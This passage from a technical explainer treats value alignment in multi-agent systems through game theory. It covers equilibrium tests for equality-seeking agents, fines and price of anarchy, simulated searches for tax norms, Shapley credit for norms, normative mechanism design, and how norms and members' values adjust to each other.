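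1. Establish the motive. Each agent plays single rounds against partners whose moves it knows, under neutral names for the actions, so that it cannot simply pick the word "cooperate". An equality-seeker should match its partner, including a partner that has no choice.
2. Let the agents play until their conduct settles. Then fix every strategy but one and search for the strategy that most raises the remaining agent's equality score. Repeat this for each agent. The largest gain shows how far the group is from an alignment equilibrium.
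3. Run the same search on wealth. If both agents cooperate throughout, each gets 60. Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, defecting in every round yields 90. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the last round yields 63.
4. Show the agent the more profitable strategy and let it choose again.

Suppose the second step shows that switching strategies would not increase equality, and the third shows that it would bring a gain in wealth. If the agent still keeps its strategy, the value explains why it stays. If it switches, the group was at an alignment equilibrium only by the evaluator's standard. If the second step shows that switching would increase equality, the group was not at an alignment equilibrium, however cooperative the agents looked.

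To test for an equilibrium, the experimenter has to fix the partners' strategies but not their moves, because a partner that plays tit-for-tat must still be able to retaliate. For language models, this means keeping the weights, prompts and memory rules the same while the conversation changes. One way to search for a better strategy is to train one agent against a frozen partner, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues did. If the search fails, that is only partial evidence of an equilibrium, because a stronger learner might find an improvement the first one missed.

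A version with many agents could test the population threshold. With 40% equality-seekers, cooperation should disappear whatever its starting level. With 60%, it should survive if more than five-sixths of the equality-seekers cooperate at the start, and collapse otherwise. Because an agent never meets itself, the group would have to be large or the calculation would have to be adjusted. Group size may also matter in other ways, since *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, 2026) reports that interacting language models develop collective biases that single models lack, and that the number of agents strongly affects how the group behaves.

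Information about other agents needs the same control. In the experiments in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), more information about peers tended to help or make no difference when individual conduct already served the group, but it could spread free-riding when individual conduct did not. Agents that value equality would be more inclined to defect if they heard that many others were defecting, so cooperation could collapse because of what the agents had heard, even if their values had not changed.

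## What such equilibria tell a designer of norms and agent populations

The designer of a group's rules can use equilibria to see how badly the group may do under the present ones and to predict how the agents will respond to changes. For both purposes, the designer has to work out the equilibria from what the agents want, and then score them by what the designer values, which may be different.

### The gap between the best result and the worst equilibrium

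A designer can make a simple diagnosis by comparing the best score that any set of strategies can reach on a value with the score at the worst equilibrium. Suppose two payoff-seekers play one round of the example game and the designer measures the average of their gain scores. The highest possible average is 1/3, which they reach by both cooperating. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives −1/3. The gap is 2/3, or a third of the scale.

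Game theorists often make this comparison with a ratio called the price of anarchy. For total wealth it is 12/6, or 2. For the gain scores it is 1/3 divided by −1/3, or −1, which is meaningless. Adding 1 to every score would change the ratio to 2, and adding 2 would change it to 1.4, but the difference would stay at 2/3. The ratio is unreliable here because the designer chose which state counts as neutral and scores zero on the scale from −1 to 1. The difference still depends on the unit, so a gap of 2/3 in gain is not necessarily worse than a gap of 1/2 in equality.

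It also helps to look at the best equilibrium. The table covers one round of the example game.

| Both agents want | Value measured | Best attainable | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Gain | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Wealth | Equality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal holdings | Gain | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Equal holdings | Equality | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If even the best equilibrium falls short, as in the first row, the designer has to change the game or the agents. In the third row, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, and the agents only need a way to settle on it, such as a public announcement. The second row shows no gap, which is another instance of the levelling-down problem.

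The 0 in the last row comes from the equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. If either agent leans slightly towards one action, this equilibrium breaks down, so a designer may disregard it.

### Fines for payoff-seekers

In the first row of the table, any fine above 3 on defection makes cooperation dominant, as does an ethical weight above 3. Nobody then defects, so nobody pays the fine and the gap closes.

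A fine too small to stop defection is worse than no fine. With a fine of 2, both agents still defect, but each keeps 1 instead of 3. The gain score drops from −1/3 to −7/9, and the gap grows from 2/3 to 10/9.

The designer could avoid this loss by dividing the fines equally between the two agents, but a defector would then get back half of its own fine, so the fine would have to exceed 6. The same would be true if the money left the system but inspectors caught only half of the defectors.

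### Searching for tax rules

When there are many rules and several values, a designer can rarely find the best norms by hand. Montes and Sierra search for them by simulation. In the tax model of Montes and Sierra, 200 agents start with random wealth between 0 and 100, and in every round the model sorts them by wealth into five groups of 40. Four norms govern a round:

1. the tax rate for each group
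2. the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%
3. the probability of catching an agent that evades its tax, which is at most 1/2
4. the fine that a caught evader pays on top of its tax

Ten agents always try to evade and the other 190 always pay. The fairness score ranges from −1, if no evaders end up in the poorest group, to 1, if all of them do. Montes and Sierra score only the final state after ten rounds, not the average over all the rounds.

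The genetic search keeps 100 candidate sets of norms. It picks pairs at random, takes the better of each pair as a parent, blends the parents' numbers to make new candidates, and carries over the five best. Each candidate's score is an average over 500 simulated runs. The search stops once a candidate scores above 0.9, so the norms it found for equality and fairness are very good by those measures but may not be the best possible.

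The table lists the norms from four searches. The third search maximised the product of the two scores, and the fourth maximised whichever average score was lower.

| Search target | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares returned (%) | Chance of catching (%) | Fine (%) | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
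| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower score | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Without taxes, equality scores 0.34 and fairness −0.59. The equality norms narrow the distribution of wealth, but most evaders end up among the richest agents. The fairness norms push evaders down the distribution, partly by moving money from the top two groups, where uncaught evaders are concentrated, to the middle. They also leave many law-abiding agents poor.

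Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree *d* under a set of norms if each of them scores at least *d*. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree −0.28 under the first set of norms and 0.74 under the last. If a set of norms truly maximizes the lower of the two scores, no other set can score higher on both values, though another might score higher on one and the same on the other. Montes and Sierra accordingly describe this idea as analogous, but not identical, to Pareto optimality. None of the four sets in the table beats another on both values, so the designer still has to choose among them. The product norms score 0.88 on fairness, higher than the norms with the harshest fine, even though they also catch fewer evaders.

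### Crediting single norms

Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from cooperative game theory to see which norms matter. Starting from a baseline under which nobody's wealth changes, they add the norms one at a time, in every order, and average how much each norm raises the score.

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares returned | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
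| Chance of catching | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Each column should add up to the improvement over the baseline. The first two do, at 0.61 and 1.52. The third adds up to 0.83, but the product score rises by 0.88, and the difference is too large to come from rounding. Tax rates have a value of 0.00 in that column but may still have an effect, because a norm can raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm never lowers the score under the equality norms, but sometimes does under the other two sets.

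They conclude from the first column that equality comes almost entirely from collecting taxes. This is misleading, because their baseline already returns the fund in equal shares, so equal redistribution continues even when the second norm is removed. Taking the same fraction of everyone's wealth does not change the Gini index, which falls only when everyone is paid the same amount back. Without evaders, a flat tax of 27% returned in equal shares would raise the equality score from about 0.33 to about 0.97 in ten rounds. A designer who abolished redistribution because of its score of 0.03 would lose most of that improvement.

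### Why the best tax rules are not an equilibrium

The agents in this model do not choose whether to pay, so the search cannot show that they would comply. Montes and Sierra deliberately simplified the model in this way. Their general method allows agents that reason, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and what share of them reason in each way.

Some of these tax rates are high enough that a payoff-seeker would keep more wealth in a given round by evading. A caught evader can lose at most all its wealth, so if inspectors catch 45% of evaders, evasion costs an agent at most 45% of its wealth on average. Under the fairness norms, honest agents in the two richest groups pay 72% and 66%. Under the product norms, evasion costs at most 31%, and four of the five groups pay more than that. Under the fourth set of norms, evasion costs at most 45%, and three groups pay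 more.

Universal payment is therefore not an equilibrium under these three sets of norms for agents that care about their wealth in the current round. The cap does not determine whether it is an equilibrium under the equality norms, whose highest tax rate is 35%. If more agents evaded, the scores in the table would no longer apply. With more than 40 evaders, the fairness formula would also need revision, because the evaders could not all fit into the poorest group.

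*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* extends the search to several values and to agents that differ from one another. It tests several evolutionary algorithms on two toy tax scenarios, one with two values and one with five, and examines how the choice of algorithm affects the norms. Someone still has to choose among the candidates that remain after such a search.

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, build the agents' response into the search for norms. Successful norms spread through the population and unsuccessful ones disappear, which leaves norms that rational agents have reason to follow. They tested the method in a simulated traffic system, where drivers have a common interest in avoiding collisions. Compliance is probably easier to achieve there than in a tax system, where every agent gains by paying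 less.

### Compliance as a move in the game

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge analyse compliance directly in *Normative System Games* (2007). A designer proposes norms that forbid certain actions, and each agent decides in advance whether to comply. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, and its utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees.

In their example, two agents share one resource, and whoever holds it can keep it or hand it over. Each agent's goals run from 0, which is always met, to 8, which is to have the resource at all times. The utilities in the table are theirs, and the last column applies their test for stability.

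| Norms | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Is it stable for both to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | – |
| Both must hand the resource over | 6 | 6 | No |
| Agent 1 must hand it over | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Agent 1 must hand it over and agent 2 must keep it | 0 | 8 | Yes |

The even-handed norm is better for both agents than having no norms, but either agent can raise its utility from 6 to 7 by breaking it while the other complies. Norms that bind only agent 1 are stable because agent 1 gets 4 whether it complies or not.

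In the last row, agent 1 is worse off than without norms, but refusing to comply would not help it, because agent 2 would still keep the resource. Ågotnes and colleagues also count these norms as Pareto efficient, since no others would make both agents better off. Norms can therefore be stable and Pareto efficient and still leave one agent with nothing.

A designer can exclude such cases by also requiring norms to be individually rational, meaning that every agent does better with them than with no norms. In this example, only the even-handed norm is individually rational, and it is not stable.

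Ågotnes and colleagues show that a computer can quickly check whether a given set of norms is stable in this sense. Deciding whether any such set exists is NP-complete, even for two agents, so no known method is fast in every case. Their model has no penalties, and the designer can only decide what to forbid.

### Implementing an outcome in equilibrium

Bulling and Dastani add sanctions in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. A norm in their model consists of a rule that defines a violation, such as parking without paying, and a sanction, such as a 50-euro fine. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to choose rules so that agents pursuing their own preferences produce the result the designer wants.

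The designer lists the combinations of preferences the agents might have and specifies which courses of events are acceptable for each combination. A set of norms implements the designer's aim in Nash equilibrium if, for every listed combination, every Nash equilibrium under those norms leads to a course of events that is acceptable for that combination.

This is stricter than the test of Ågotnes and colleagues, who require only that universal compliance be one of the equilibria. *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* treats two problems separately, using some norms to create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour and others to rule out the equilibria without it. It also accounts for the cost of restrictions, which may arise once for each restriction or every time the restriction applies.

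In the example game, the two aims can require different fines. Suppose inspectors catch every defector, the fines leave the system, and the designer wants mutual cooperation.

| Both agents want | Fine that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium | Fine that leaves no other equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Their own wealth | At least 3 | Above 3 |
| Their own wealth minus half the gap | None needed | Above 5 |
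| Equal holdings only | None needed | No fine is enough |

The agents in the second row already cooperate with a cooperator, but against a defector they need a strong reason to do so. With a fine *F* of up to 9, defecting against a defector gives such an agent 3 − *F*. Cooperating leaves it with nothing and a gap of 9 − *F*, which is worth −(9 − *F*)/2. Cooperation is better when

−(9 − *F*)/2 > 3 − *F*, that is, *F* > 5.

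These agents need a higher fine than payoff-seekers because a lone cooperator both loses wealth and falls behind. A designer who does not know which kind of agent will play has to set the fine above 5.

Two agents that want only equal holdings can always keep defecting, because they pay the same fine and remain equal. To stop them, the designer would have to make defection impossible or help them coordinate.

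A norm can bring about the outcome its designer wants and still leave the agents worse off. In an example from Bulling and Dastani, two agents each show heads or tails, and with one combination of preferences both want the result of showing different sides. To prevent that result, the designer imposes a norm that makes it unavailable. In both of the new equilibria, the agents show the same side, as the designer intended, and each gets 0 instead of 1.

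Bulling and Dastani (2016), in *Norm-based mechanism design*, study how hard it is to check whether given norms have the intended effect and whether any suitable norms exist. For Nash equilibrium, they place these problems at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Exact answers are therefore most realistic for small systems.

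### When norms and values adjust to each other

Implementation takes the agents' preferences as given, but Ajmeri and colleagues let both norms and values change. They study systems in which each member is a person or organisation paired with a software agent that acts on its behalf. In a value-norm equilibrium, members can act on their values without breaking the norms. Ajmeri and colleagues describe how norms can be revised and how reflection may lead a member to rank its values differently or recognise one it was not aware of.

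An equilibrium defined over values shows why the agents comply, which a Nash equilibrium over payoffs does not. With a fine of 4, the compliance rate is 100% both for two payoff-seekers and for two agents that give each other's wealth the same weight as their own. If the fine were removed, the payoff-seekers would stop cooperating and the other pair would continue. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that existing metrics, such as compliance rates and enforcement costs, do not distinguish members who accept a norm from members who fear the sanction.

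The definition is not precise enough for calculation. For example, it is unclear whether a norm to cooperate agrees with the values of a payoff-seeker, A. The norm forbids the action that would bring A the most wealth, but if both agents obey it, A gets 6 instead of 3 and might well vote for it. Agreement between a norm and the agents' values is also not always good. Two equality-seekers can obey a norm to defect and stay equal, but with only 3 each.

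Ajmeri and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, and most of the tools do not exist yet. Researchers would first need a common way to represent norms, which people usually write down, and values, which observers often have to infer from behaviour. They would then need measures of misalignment for individuals, for groups and over time. They would also need to estimate two tipping points: how far values must shift before the norms change, and when a norm starts to permanently change group members' values.

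Whether a norm and its members' values converge also depends on how fast each adjusts. In a toy model, let *n* be how strict a norm is and *v* how strict the members want it to be. In each period, the organisation closes a fraction *a* of the difference between *n* and *v*, and the members close a fraction *b*, so the difference is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. If both fractions are 0.1, the difference shrinks by a fifth each period. If both are 0.75, it halves each period but also changes sign, so the norm is alternately too strict and too lax. If each side moves by more than the whole difference, the difference grows. This fits the warning by Ajmeri and colleagues that values and norms that change too quickly can make a system unstable.

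### Agreement by changing the members

In the toy model, the two sides eventually meet at

(*b* × the original norm + *a* × the members' original view) / (*a* + *b*),

provided that neither overreacts. If *a* is 0, only the members move, and if *b* is 0, only the norm does. The disagreement disappears either way, so an organisation that tracks only the disagreement could count it as a success to have talked its members out of their values.

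There are reasons to want members to change their values somewhat. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that otherwise an organisation may have to follow every passing or idiosyncratic demand, or deal with lasting conflicts through ever more rigid or complex norms. In some settings, people expect their values to change. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes work on simulations that could bring firefighting students' values closer to those of their fire department. These students have at least chosen the profession and can know what the training is for.

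In a harder case, which Ajmeri and colleagues list as an example of misalignment, a lung patient works with people who don't wear masks. Persuading the patient to stop minding might be the easiest way to reach agreement, but it wouldn't protect the patient's lungs. Averaging over all members would make this look attractive, because changing one person's mind takes less effort than changing everyone else's habits.

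Software agents add another risk because a developer can easily retrain them. If an agent's values change but those of the person it represents do not, the system appears to be in agreement while the person still objects. Ajmeri and colleagues propose that agents consult the person when necessary, that others be able to audit the process, and that it not undermine autonomy and pluralism. They also think that some disobedience can be desirable and that an organisation can learn from small, justified violations. An organisation that trained its members not to object would lose that information.

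An organisation could reduce these risks by judging each new arrangement by its members' values both before and after the change, and by reporting how far each side moved. Revising the norm first is usually safer, because people can see and contest a new rule more easily than a gradual change in their own values.

### What a designer has to specify

A designer cannot derive a fine, a tax rate or an equilibrium gap from the name of a value alone. The following also have to be settled:

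- The formula for the value and the period it covers. Osman notes that the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index are only three of many formulas for income inequality. With Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, Osman's group is trying to learn formulas for beneficence and three other medical principles from doctors' judgments of patient cases.
- How to combine the scores of different agents and different values.
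- What the agents want, and in what proportions. The population threshold for equality-seekers shows that a change in the mix can end cooperation.
- What the agents can do and what they know about each other. Their options must include breaking the norms.
- Which norms are possible, how often inspectors detect violations, and where the fines go.
- Whether the desired outcome has to be the only equilibrium or just one of several.
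- Whether anyone may try to change the members' values, and with whose consent.

A designer might want mutual cooperation to be the only equilibrium in one round of the example game, knowing that each agent values either wealth or wealth minus half the gap. If inspectors catch every defector and fines leave the system, the fine has to exceed 5. It has to exceed 7.5 if inspectors instead catch each defector independently with probability one half, or if they catch every defector but the fines are split equally between the two agents.
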